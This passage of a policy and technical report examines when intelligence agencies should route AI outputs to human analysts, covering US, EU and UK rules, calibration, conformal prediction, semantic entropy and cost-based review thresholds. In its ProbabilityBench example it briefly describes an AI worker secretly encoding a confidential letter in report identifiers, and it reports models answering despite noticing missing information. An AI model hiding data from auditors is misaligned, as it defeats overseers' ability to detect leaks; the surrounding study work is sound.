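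Section D.6 is more likely to still be in force, since it doesn't refer to NSM-25. NSPM-11 also directs agency heads to update their policies once new guidance has come out, which suggests that existing policies remain in force until then. Someone could argue that the directive is itself "associated guidance", because its introduction describes it as advancing NSM-25's goals. But NSPM-11 doesn't forbid labels or review, so an agency risks little by continuing to follow D.6, and may be breaking a directive still in force if it stops.

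ODNI has publicly amended the directive once, in response to executive orders of January 2025, mainly on diversity programmes and gender. The amendment was technical, and D.6 remains in the amended text. As of mid-October 2026, ODNI does not appear to have published a revision in response to NSPM-11.

NSPM-11 gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those rules call for human oversight of high-impact uses. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* reported that the president re-established the committee a week after giving it this task. No public version of the policy seems to have appeared by mid-October. A classified annex to NSPM-11 was also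 due on 3 September, so agencies may have instructions on referral to human analysts that outsiders can't read.

A task force that Trump set up on 4 October could also propose rules. Led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, it has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Clayton has spoken mainly about making AI companies report incidents, which would not establish when an intelligence agency should call an analyst. The president has also told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so an agency searching new documents for the old term could miss a rule that applies to it.

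The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, argued that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to rights and gives agencies little idea of how to protect them. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC pointed out that NSM-25's framework had banned certain uses, identified others for closer scrutiny and set minimum practices, and that the new memorandum has no equivalent. EPIC also objected that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because US law protects many noncitizens too. An agency that took the phrase literally might require review when software matches a citizen to a terrorist watch list but not when it matches a permanent resident.

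Nguyen and Horowitz, two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, were less critical. They assess the memorandum separately in their joint article, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sees it as requiring both speed and safeguards. He approves of how it sets precise standards for AI systems and makes commanders and agency heads accountable. He thinks it leaves open who decides what counts as lawful use, and he wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law.

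Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change, because both administrations wanted people to remain responsible for what AI does. But he doubts whether others will trust this White House to carry out the policy, and argues that accountability only works if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. By contrast, Michael Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read the memorandum and an executive order of the same week as signs of a more cautious approach than the administration had taken before.

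EPIC is right that specific rules about what an analyst must see have gone, and the experts' points about accountability don't replace them. But the old framework reserved only a few decisions for people, and it let agencies release AI-written analysis without anyone reading it, provided they labelled it. The loss is therefore smaller than it first appears, at least while agencies still follow D.6. Nguyen's proposal would be more permanent, because a referral that Congress had written into law would not have disappeared with NSM-25, which lasted about nineteen months.

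### Likelihood and confidence in a machine-written report

Older standards apply to finished analysis whether a person or a machine drafts it. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, issued in its current form in 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. Directive 505 also requires agencies, where relevant, to design AI so that personnel can meet these standards.

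Directive 203 separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgement about it. It gives set phrases for ranges of likelihood, such as "roughly even chance" for 45 to 55 per cent. Confidence depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. Analysts may not state both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

In the earlier example, an analyst put the chance that 95 vehicles were preparing to deploy at 52.5 per cent, which in the directive's terms is a roughly even chance. She would then explain in a separate sentence that she has low confidence in this judgement, because it depends heavily on her estimate of how often this army sets up a hospital during exercises. A commander should read that low confidence as a reason to order another satellite image. If she had the same probability but excellent evidence, another image would be less likely to help.

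A fair coin shows how likelihood differs from confidence. The likelihood of heads is 50 per cent, and anyone who has tested the coin can hold that judgement with high confidence.

Software usually attaches a single number to a result, at best a likelihood. A vehicle detector's score of 0.97 is not "high confidence" in the directive's sense, because the score does not reflect whether the adversary owns decoys. An agency that copied such scores into its reports as confidence levels would mislead its readers.

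A language model that drafts assessments can write "we assess with high confidence" because analysts often use the phrase, whether or not the evidence justifies it. If it treats several reports from one informant as independent, it may express high confidence in a judgement that rests on one person's word. To avoid this mistake, the model needs a record of where each report came from, which the agency may have removed to protect the informant.

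An agency should therefore require a machine-written report to give the likelihood and the confidence separately, with a reason for the confidence that a reader can check. An analyst who reads "High confidence, because two satellite images and an intercept agree" can look up the images and the intercept.

Directive 203 does not require a person to check each draft, so by the earlier test it creates no mandatory referral. An agency could sensibly require referral for any report that states a confidence level, because weighing the sources often takes contextual judgement.

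### Individual review of passenger matches in Europe

European law on air passengers has the clearest example of compulsory review. Under EU Directive 2016/681, airlines send passenger name records (booking details such as the itinerary and means of payment) to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the records with police databases to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. It can also check the records against preset criteria, such as a combination of route and payment method that drug smugglers often use.

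A member of the unit's staff must individually review every positive match "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. A unit that forwarded matches without this review would break the law even if every match were correct. Passengers whom the software doesn't flag get no such review. The authority that receives a match must not make a decision that seriously affects the passenger based solely on the automated processing.

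The rule came before the EU's Court of Justice after the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data. In June 2022, in case C-817/19, the court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It noted that individual review in 2018 and 2019 had found that at least five out of six people identified by the software were wrongly matched.

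That is a strong argument for keeping the review. If the software flags 600 people, reviewers will reject at least 500 of them, and without the review all 600 names might go to the police. But the figure doesn't measure how accurate the reviewers are, because some of the people they reject may be smugglers and some of those they don't reject may be innocent.

The court also said that member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and that each unit must set objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Without shared criteria, one officer might reject a match because the dates of birth differ while a colleague passes a similar one. Reviewers must also check that the match is not discriminatory, and the unit must keep records so that others can check whether its work is lawful. Where the reviewer and the software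 disagree, the authorities should prefer the reviewer's finding.

The court also held that the directive's requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. For example, if such a system gave one-way tickets more weight after last week's arrests, nobody would have set that weight in advance.

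It is less clear whether a unit may use a model that has learned from past cases but no longer changes. Someone could test and approve such a model before use, which would answer the objection about unreviewed changes. But the court was also concerned that opaque AI can make it impossible to understand why a program produced a match, which could deprive passengers of an effective way to challenge it. A large neural network can be just as opaque after its developers stop training it. A short list of weighted criteria that people can read would be much easier to defend.

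The same reasoning helps with review in general. A reviewer who receives a name and a score of 0.9 can do little but repeat the search. If the unit also supplies the criteria that produced the match, she can see that the match relied on a one-way ticket and then find the return ticket the passenger bought separately.

### Automated decisions in Britain and face matches in the EU

Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018 sets separate data protection rules for Britain's intelligence services. As originally passed, section 96 barred a service from making a decision that significantly affects a person solely by automated processing of that person's data. The exceptions included decisions that the law requires or authorises. For those, section 97 required the service to notify the person, who then had a month to ask it to reconsider the decision or make a new one that was not solely automated.

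Section 96 required human involvement before the decision, while section 97 allowed review afterwards and only on request. The second arrangement is hard to apply to covert work, because a service can't tell a suspected spy that software has selected him for surveillance. The Act lets the services set aside these rights where national security requires it. Parliament has since amended the provisions on automated decisions, so a service compiling its list must use the current wording, especially on how much human involvement is enough.

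The EU's AI Act sets a stricter check for remote biometric identification, such as searching a police database for a face caught on a street camera. Under Article 14, the organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This is one of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. It does not cover passport gates, where the software only confirms a traveller's claimed identity and wrong matches are much rarer.

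EU or national law can remove the two-person requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It could therefore require two people to confirm a match when a police force uses face-matching software, but require no confirmation when an intelligence service uses the same software.

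An intelligence service could still adopt the two-person check voluntarily for matches that might lead to an arrest or an attack. The check adds little unless the second person works separately, because a reviewer who sees that the first has written "confirmed" on the file may just agree.

### Compiling the list

An agency should begin each entry by describing the result in terms its software can recognise. For example, software can act on "any match that would add a named person to a watch list", but "a decision significantly affecting a person" is too vague. The agency's lawyers can then decide whether the description covers everything the law requires. If they are unsure, the agency should refer too many results at first, since it can remove an unnecessary referral later but may not be able to undo an unlawful arrest.

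Each entry should also include who reviews the result and at what stage. A person might have to approve it before release, or only reconsider it when someone complains. The entry should also include the legal or policy basis, any exception, and who can grant a waiver. If a rule disappears, as NSM-25's did, the agency can find every referral that depended on it and decide whether the reason for it still holds.

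No single organisation would have all of the entries below, but they show how the rules translate into referrals.

| Result | Basis | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger match in an EU member state | Law: Directive 2016/681 | A person reviews every match against written criteria before passing it on |
| A face match from an EU police search of a database | Law: EU AI Act, unless EU or national law removes the requirement | Two people confirm it separately before anyone acts |
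| An automated decision about a person by a British intelligence service | Law: Data Protection Act 2018, with exceptions | A person takes part in the decision, or the service reviews it afterwards where the law allows |
| A proposal to list someone as a suspected terrorist in the US | The agency's choice; NSM-25's framework presumed it high-impact | An analyst checks the identity and evidence before listing |
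| A finished US assessment that software has drafted | Directive 505 requires a label; review is the agency's choice | An analyst checks the main judgements before release, and the agency labels the report |
| A machine translation that a US agency circulates as raw material | Directive 505 requires a label, with exceptions | The agency labels it and refers only doubtful passages |

No court will object if the agency lets the entries it adopted by choice lapse. A busy unit may stop checking proposed listings for a week and see no consequences. The agency should therefore name an official who must approve any such change in writing, and who is not the head of the unit whose workload would fall.

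A result that must be referred to a person must also be referred when another system reuses it. Suppose software matches a face to a suspect, and a second system names the suspect in a daily summary. If the agency refers only the matching software's alerts, the name can reach a minister in the summary before anyone has checked the face. The agency should hold back the summary until a person has confirmed the match, or keep the name out of it.

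## Measuring uncertainty and finding results with several plausible readings

A list of mandatory referrals covers the kinds of result that an agency can name in advance. For other results, the agency needs a way to tell which ones are doubtful. Most systems give a single confidence score, but very different problems can produce the same score.

In an invented intercept, a man under surveillance says on the telephone, "We'll settle the driver on Thursday." In his language the verb can mean to pay someone, to find someone a home, or to kill someone. The translation software returns "We'll pay the driver on Thursday", with a score of 0.7.

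### Three conditions behind one score

An automated interpretation of a recorded sentence may be uncertain for several reasons. Static may have covered half the sentence, leaving too little evidence. The recording may be clear but in a dialect that hardly appears in the software's training data. Or the recording and the software may both be excellent, but the sentence has three plausible readings.

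More data would cure some of these conditions, but it has to be the right data.

| Condition | Would more training data help? | Would more collection help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | Not much | Yes, a clearer or fuller recording |
| Evidence unlike the training data | Yes, examples of the dialect | Not by itself |
| Good evidence that fits several readings | Only until the software has learned all the readings | Only if it separates the readings |

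A second perfect recording of the sentence would not show what the man meant. Learning that he owes the driver money might.

Missing evidence limits even perfect software. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with simulated cases whose true probabilities could be calculated. In one, an AI worker files reports under 16-letter identifiers, and half the time it secretly writes a confidential letter into the identifier at an agreed position. An auditor who knows the confidential letter and finds it there can put the chance of a leak at 96 per cent. If the auditor knows only that it is one of eight letters, and finds one of those eight, the chance is 76 per cent. This missing knowledge raises the lowest error rate that any software could achieve across all reports, however well trained, from 1.9 to 14.5 per cent.

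Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds, epistemic and aleatoric. According to *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data or a better model, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the material itself. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) classes uncertainty about material unlike the training data as epistemic, but calls the two-way division too crude for language models. The division is also too crude for deciding what to do with an intercept, because ambiguity can sometimes be resolved even though aleatoric uncertainty is supposedly irreducible. A user can rephrase an ambiguous question. An intelligence service can't ask the speaker on an intercepted call to rephrase, but it can look for other facts about the people involved.

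### Calibrated probabilities

To calibrate a score, an agency takes past results that it has checked, groups them by score, and compares each group's score with the share that proved right. If the software gave 200 translations a score of about 0.9 and 150 of them were right, the agency should read a later score of 0.9 as a 75% chance that the translation is right.

The expected calibration error, a common summary of these gaps, is their average weighted by group size. If the software also gave 200 translations a score of 0.6 and 120 were right, that group has no gap. The first group's gap is 15 percentage points, so the average is 7.5 points.

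The correction holds only while new material resembles the material the agency checked. If the surveillance moves to a group that uses code words, a score of 0.9 may no longer mean 0.75, and the score itself won't show the change.

Well-calibrated scores can also be useless. In another simulation by Dai and colleagues, a scientific conference accepts 24 per cent of the papers it receives. Software that gave every paper a 24 per cent chance of acceptance would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not help anyone choose which papers to read. An agency should therefore also check whether right results tend to score higher than wrong ones.

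### Disagreement among different models

An agency can give the same intercept to several models and compare their probabilities. Suppose the only possible readings are "pay" and "kill". Two models might each give "kill" a probability of 50 per cent, or one might give it 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent. The average is 50 per cent in both cases, but in the second the models strongly disagree.

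Entropy, a measure of how widely probabilities are spread, can be used to separate disagreement between models from each model's own uncertainty. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The agency averages the models' probabilities, calculates the entropy of that average, and subtracts the average of the models' own entropies. The difference measures how much the models disagree.

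When both models give a probability of 50 per cent, the calculation is 1 − 1 = 0. Both results indicate that the sentence is ambiguous, so an analyst should look for context. When the models give 99 and 1 per cent, the calculation is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. At least one model is badly overconfident, so a linguist should check the translation itself. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, describes methods that combine several language models to distinguish unclear input from gaps in a model's knowledge.

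This works less well when the models make the same mistakes. If three models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about one time in 1,000. But if most of those errors come from slang that appears in none of their training data, all three could be wrong on as many as 8 per cent of intercepts.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces the single best label with a list built to contain the right label at a chosen rate. Suppose the agency wants a rate of at least 90 per cent and has 99 past uses of the verb whose meanings it has confirmed. For each use, it looks up the probability that the software gave to the correct meaning, then sorts these probabilities from lowest to highest. The tenth lowest becomes the cutoff. If that is 0.15, the list for a new sentence will include every meaning with a probability of at least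 0.15.

The cutoff works because the new sentence is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ordering, provided that it comes from the same mix of cases as the 99 old ones. Its correct meaning therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of reaching the cutoff, even if the probabilities aren't calibrated.

Suppose the software assigns probabilities of 0.70 to "pay", 0.20 to "find him a home" and 0.10 to "kill" as readings of the intercept. The list contains the first two but not "kill". If the agency asks for 95 per cent instead, the cutoff becomes the fifth lowest probability. If that is 0.08, the list also includes "kill".

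The 90 per cent is an average over all cases, so the software can reach it while failing on all the important ones. If one use in twenty is a threat, the software could omit the correct meaning of every threat and still reach 90 per cent, as long as it lists the correct meaning for about 95 per cent of the other uses. An agency can set a separate cutoff for threats only if it has enough confirmed threats. The list also cannot contain a meaning that the software never scored.

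### Semantic entropy

A drafting or translating model can express one meaning in many ways, so counting different sentences would overstate its uncertainty. Semantic entropy measures the spread of meanings instead. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), which credits the method to Farquhar and colleagues, describes three steps: collect several answers to the same question, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy across the groups. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. For example, "We'll pay the driver on Thursday" and "The driver gets his money on Thursday" would be in one group.

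*HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple version that uses each group's share of the answers as its probability. If seven of ten answers mean "pay", two mean "find him a home" and one means "kill", the entropy is about 1.16 bits. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0.

High entropy doesn't always mean that an answer is wrong. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of asking what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. "Anagram" and "dyslexia" are both acceptable, so a model that alternates between them looks unreliable even though it is right every time. Entropy can also be unstable, because small changes to a model can greatly alter the probabilities it is calculated from, according to *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026).

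Low entropy on an ambiguous sentence is the more dangerous failure. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested for it with 539 sets of three related questions. Each set had one question with a single right answer, one that accepted any of several right answers, and one that nobody could answer without more detail. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models and scored each measure on how well it picked out the answers to discard, with 1 being the best possible score and 0 being no better than chance.

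| Questions in the test | Semantic entropy | Confidence the model states |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.589 | 0.611 |
| Several right answers | 0.429 | 0.262 |
| One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | 0.444 | 0.422 |
| All three kinds | 0.425 | 0.319 |

Every measure did worse when questions had several right answers or were ambiguous. The models' responses to ambiguous questions almost never included a request for clarification. Instead, they answered one interpretation, and the measures showed less uncertainty for these answers than for ordinary mistakes. The questions tested general knowledge, and none of the models was a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before answering. Newer systems may do better, but an agency would have to test that on its own intercepts.

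### Why repeated answers can agree and all be wrong

A language model chooses each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, and its training sets the weights. Asking the model the same question repeatedly therefore shows how the weights are spread, but doesn't provide independent evidence about the man on the telephone.

If the training data used the verb almost entirely for paying bills, the model might translate it as "pay" 99 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of ten-answer batches would then contain only "pay", whatever the man meant. Sampling a hundred answers would not remove this bias, because they would all come from the same weights. Even if the model produces "kill" in one answer out of ten, about a third of ten-answer batches will not include it.

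None of this appears in the finished translation. "We'll pay the driver on Thursday" is a normal English sentence, so an analyst who doesn't speak the original language has no reason to question it. The analyst also can't tell from the English whether the software considered the other meanings or never produced them.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that answers are often unnecessary or misleading for judging ambiguity. It proposes estimating ambiguity from the input's possible interpretations instead, and reports that this detects ambiguous questions better and more efficiently. For an intercepted sentence, this means asking the software for the possible meanings before asking for a translation.

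### How reliable a language model's stated confidence is

The simplest way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models and 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, and ran the test three times. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, particular words in well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

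The test used the Brier score, on which lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 per cent confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test.

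The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so the best scores don't prove that those models judge their own reliability well. A bad score alone doesn't show what went wrong. ffrench-Constant and colleagues traced most of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's bad score to severe overconfidence on the questions about spatial reasoning and particular words. A system that refers only low-confidence results to an analyst would miss these overconfident errors.

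The same stated confidence can also correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models. Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes a chart-reading test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98 per cent, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97 per cent of the time and Gemini 84 per cent. An agency that switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Gemini and kept its referral threshold would let through several times as many errors.

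Sánchez also ran a test closer to intelligence work, in which six models answered each of 41 questions three times by searching a folder of invented financial documents. With only the relevant documents in the folder, they were right 83 to 89 per cent of the time. With irrelevant documents added, accuracy fell to between 67 and 81 per cent, and on the questions that needed five linked look-ups it ranged from 38 to 71 per cent. According to the paper, the models' stated confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong. An audit of the automatic grader found that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how the grader marked answers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

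An agency is most likely to skip review when a model is highly confident, and an average calibration error can hide how large the error is at that level. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that no model it tested was well calibrated on proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had the same average error, 12 percentage points, but at the highest level of confidence GPT-5.2's error was under 1 point while Gemini's was still 12. An agency could reasonably leave GPT-5.2's most confident proofs unchecked, but this result wouldn't justify skipping review of its translations.

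A model can also be better at ranking its answers than at giving their probabilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had it attempt the other 87. When a conjecture it settled was paired with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher probability about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A ranking this accurate can help decide which results people check first, but it is too weak to decide which results can go unchecked.

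Showing a model past cases doesn't reliably make its probabilities more accurate. When Dai and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna 50 past decisions from the simulated conference, the average gap between its probabilities and the true ones roughly doubled, from 0.199 to 0.411 on their scale. For Jev, a model designed for making decisions, the gap shrank from 0.248 to 0.203. An agency that adds past cases to a model's instructions should therefore measure how they affect the model's accuracy.

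### Whether models stop when information is missing

A model that declined to answer when it lacked information would show which questions to refer to a human analyst. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including over 35,000 questions that had no proper answer. One question was how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, with no weight given for the dog. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining such questions. Training models to reason made them decline 24 per cent less often on average, and some gave a definite answer after writing out reasons to doubt it.

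Those models are now old, but a later study found a similar problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that the models tested declined to answer only 18.6 to 41.4 per cent of questions that lacked necessary information. Extra training raised this rate from 21.1 to 63.6 per cent for one model, a version of Qwen3. After this training, the model noted the missing information in its written reasoning in 77.8 per cent of cases, so it still sometimes identified the gap and answered anyway.

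Gu and colleagues then trained models to decide whether a question had an answer before trying to solve it, and to stop if it didn't. After this training, models that had identified a gap declined to answer nearly every time. An agency that cannot retrain its model can first ask it whether the material is sufficient and, if it says no, send that result to an analyst before the software drafts anything. The agency can also search the model's written reasoning for doubts that the final answer leaves out. Neither step will catch the intercept about the driver if the software treats "pay" as the verb's only meaning, because then nothing appears to be missing.

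### Referring when the readings lead to different actions

An agency needs to find the ambiguities that matter to a decision rather than settle every ambiguity, and it can find them in four steps.

1. Ask for every plausible reading before asking for the best one. Use more than one model, and add meanings from a glossary that the agency's linguists keep.
2. Write down what a decision-maker would do if each reading were true. The people who act on the intelligence should agree these responses in advance.
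3. Combine readings that lead to the same action.
4. If more than one action remains, refer the result to an analyst, along with the full list of readings.

For the intercept, suppose that the linguists' records of how similar groups have used the verb give these probabilities.

| Reading | Probability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the driver | 70% | File the intercept |
| Find him a home | 20% | File the intercept |
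| Kill him | 10% | Warn the police before Thursday |

The service combines the readings about paying and housing the driver because they call for the same response. That leaves a 90 per cent chance that it should file the intercept and a 10 per cent chance that it should warn the police. Because these actions differ, an analyst must see the intercept, even though the most likely translation is harmless.

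Relying on semantic entropy alone could send the wrong intercept to an analyst. Suppose that in another intercept a smuggler says when his boat will arrive, using a word that is equally likely to mean afternoon, evening or night. Customs officers would watch the harbour from noon whichever he meant. The three readings about the boat have an entropy of 1.58 bits, compared with 1.16 for the readings about the driver. A rule that referred every intercept above 1.3 bits would therefore send the analyst the one about the boat and file the one about the driver, even though the latter may concern a murder.

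The exact probabilities matter little at this point, because the intercept should go to an analyst whether the chance of a killing is 5 per cent or 20. At one in a million it probably shouldn't, and the agency needs a cost-based rule to set the cutoff between one in a million and 5 per cent.

The procedure still depends on somebody thinking of the dangerous reading. One remedy is to ask the software whether any reading would require a warning, an arrest or the use of force. This can turn up "kill" when the model would otherwise always write "pay". It will also flag many harmless messages, because even a message about collecting a cake can be given a sinister meaning. The agency can limit these false alarms by requiring some evidence for the reading, such as a recorded use of the verb in that sense, but it will then miss new code words.

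### Weighing the readings against the evidence

Once an analyst has the list, she must judge which reading fits best. A well-known method for this is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst puts the readings across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each reading. She then tries to reject readings instead of confirming a favourite, and keeps the one with the least evidence against it.

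Suppose she learns two facts about the driver.

| Evidence | Pay him | Find him a home | Kill him |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has just signed a long lease on a flat | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Police held him overnight last week, then released him | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

The lease counts against the explanation "finding him a home". The arrest is consistent with every explanation, so it makes no difference in the simplest form of the method.

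But the arrest should make a large difference, because the group may suspect that the driver talked to the police. Suppose the analyst estimates that a recent arrest would precede 5 per cent of ordinary payments to drivers and 40 per cent of killings. If she rules out the housing reading, the original probabilities of 70 and 10 per cent become 87.5 for "pay" and 12.5 for "kill". Multiplying these by 5 and 40 per cent, and rescaling the results to add up to 100, gives about 47 per cent for "pay" and 53 for "kill". The arrest, which had been described only as "consistent", therefore makes "kill" the more likely reading.

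Some versions of the method grade or weight the evidence, which reduces the problem. The table also lets a colleague see which explanations the analyst considered and challenge any of the marks. But it can't support or reject an explanation she left out, and a clear record doesn't prove that her judgement is accurate. An agency can test whether the method helps its own analysts by giving two groups the same closed cases, asking only one group to use the table, and scoring the probabilities both groups give.

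### When confident software asks for a person

Software that can refer cases to a human doesn't always refer the ones it is least confident about. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a healthcare system in which language models played the parts of nurses, doctors and specialists, arranged in up to three tiers. Each model gave a level of risk, its confidence in that assessment, its reasoning, and a recommendation on whether to pass the case up. When the system asked for a human doctor, the last model to handle the case was typically more confident than when the system didn't ask. The system had rated most of the cases with confidence above about 0.90 as high or critical risk.

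This makes sense because the confidence was in the assessment of risk. If a model estimates a 95 per cent probability that a patient is in danger, it should call a doctor. Similarly, an analyst should see a sentence that translation software identifies as a death threat, even when the software's confidence in that reading is high.

The study is weak evidence about how often such requests are right. The models supplied both the confidence and the risk ratings, and the system was instructed to assign cases to tiers by complexity and risk, so part of the pattern may reflect those instructions. Kim and colleagues describe the difference in confidence as significant, but they state in their checklist that they did not report statistical significance.

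The study included only six doctors and 20 scenarios. The doctors agreed moderately well about when human oversight was necessary, but hardly at all about whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks. Their feedback raised the number of correct answers from eight to twelve. That suggests that people can improve the results, but not that the system could identify which cases needed their help.

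Nobody in the scenarios was trying to make a dangerous case look routine, but in intelligence work a group planning a murder may choose its words so that software rates the call as harmless. An agency can still borrow the idea of recording risk separately from confidence, so that a high confidence score for the reading "pay" doesn't cancel a referral made because the sentence might mean "kill".

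## Setting the threshold from error costs, base rates and analysts' time

An agency can set the cutoff for results such as the intercept about the driver by comparing the costs of dismissing a result, acting on it and referring it to an analyst.

### The cost of dismissing, acting or referring

Let p be the calibrated probability that a result is genuine, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of acting on a false positive, and r the cost of a review. The three costs must be in the same unit, which here is the five minutes an analyst spends on one review, so r = 1.

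If the agency dismisses the result, it loses M when the result is genuine, an average loss of pM. If it acts without review, it loses F when the result is false, an average loss of (1 − p)F. If it refers the result to a reviewer who never makes a mistake, it loses only r.

Referral has a lower expected loss than dismissal when r < pM, or p > r/M. It has a lower expected loss than acting when r < (1 − p)F, or p < 1 − r/F. The review band is the range between these two limits. Suppose the loss is 1 unit for a review (r), 1,000 units for a miss (M), and 50 units for a mistaken warning (F), which takes up about four hours of police work. The agency should then refer every result with a probability between 0.001 and 0.98.

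The band disappears if review takes too much of an analyst's time. With a flawless reviewer, the band exists only if r is less than MF/(M + F), which is 47.6 units here. A review that took more than about four hours would therefore not be worthwhile at any probability.

The idea comes from Chow's reject rule, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) credits to a 1970 paper. In the rule's two-class form, every error costs 1, a referral costs c, and the software refers when p lies between c and 1 − c. The limits above give the same range when M and F are 1 and r is c. Researchers still use the rule as the standard for the best possible referral, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) justifies a newer method partly by proving that it can match Chow's.

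### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers reject some genuine results and approve some false ones. Call the first share m and the second f. Referral now costs r + pmM + (1 − p)fF, because the agency pays for the review and also for the reviewer's mistakes. Comparing this with the cost of dismissing and of acting gives new limits:

- lower limit: (r + fF) / ((1 − m)M + fF)
- upper limit: ((1 − f)F − r) / ((1 − f)F + mM)

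Suppose the reviewer rejects 20 per cent of genuine results and approves 5 per cent of false ones. If M is 1,000 and F is 50, the review band shrinks from 0.001–0.98 to about 0.004–0.19. If F is instead 5,000, perhaps because acting means arresting someone, the band is about 0.24–0.96.

The average costs at two probabilities show why the band moves.

| Probability that the result is genuine | F | Dismiss | Act | Refer | Cheapest |
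|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 100 | 45 | 23 | Refer |
| 30% | 50 | 300 | 35 | 63 | Act |
| 10% | 5,000 | 100 | 4,500 | 246 | Dismiss |
| 30% | 5,000 | 300 | 3,500 | 236 | Refer |

When a false alarm costs only 50 units, the main risk is that the reviewer rejects a genuine threat. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a threat is genuine, those rejections cost 60 units on average, more than the 35 it would cost to warn the police every time. When a false alarm costs 5,000 units, the main risk is that the reviewer approves a false threat. If the chance that a threat is genuine is 10 per cent, those approvals cost 225 units on average, while dismissing everything costs only 100.

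The model omits a third outcome, in which the analyst neither approves nor rejects the result but collects more evidence. This is part of the reason it may seem reckless to dismiss a result that has a 10 per cent chance of being genuine. Suppose another satellite image costs 20 units and cuts both of the reviewer's error rates to 1 per cent. In the third row, ordering the image and then reviewing costs 67 units, less than dismissal. This option has the lowest cost in all four rows, provided the image arrives before the decision is due.

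The rule also applies only to results that are not on the agency's list of mandatory referrals.

### Imperfect probabilities and unequal reviews

*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes Chow's analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections as one of the first. Chow assumed that the software knew the exact probabilities, but the paper reports that Fumera and colleagues later found that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimates are far off.

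A lower limit of 0.4 per cent is especially hard to apply. If an agency checks 1,000 results that the software scored at about 0.4 per cent and finds four genuine ones, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The agency therefore can't be sure whether those results are above or below the limit.

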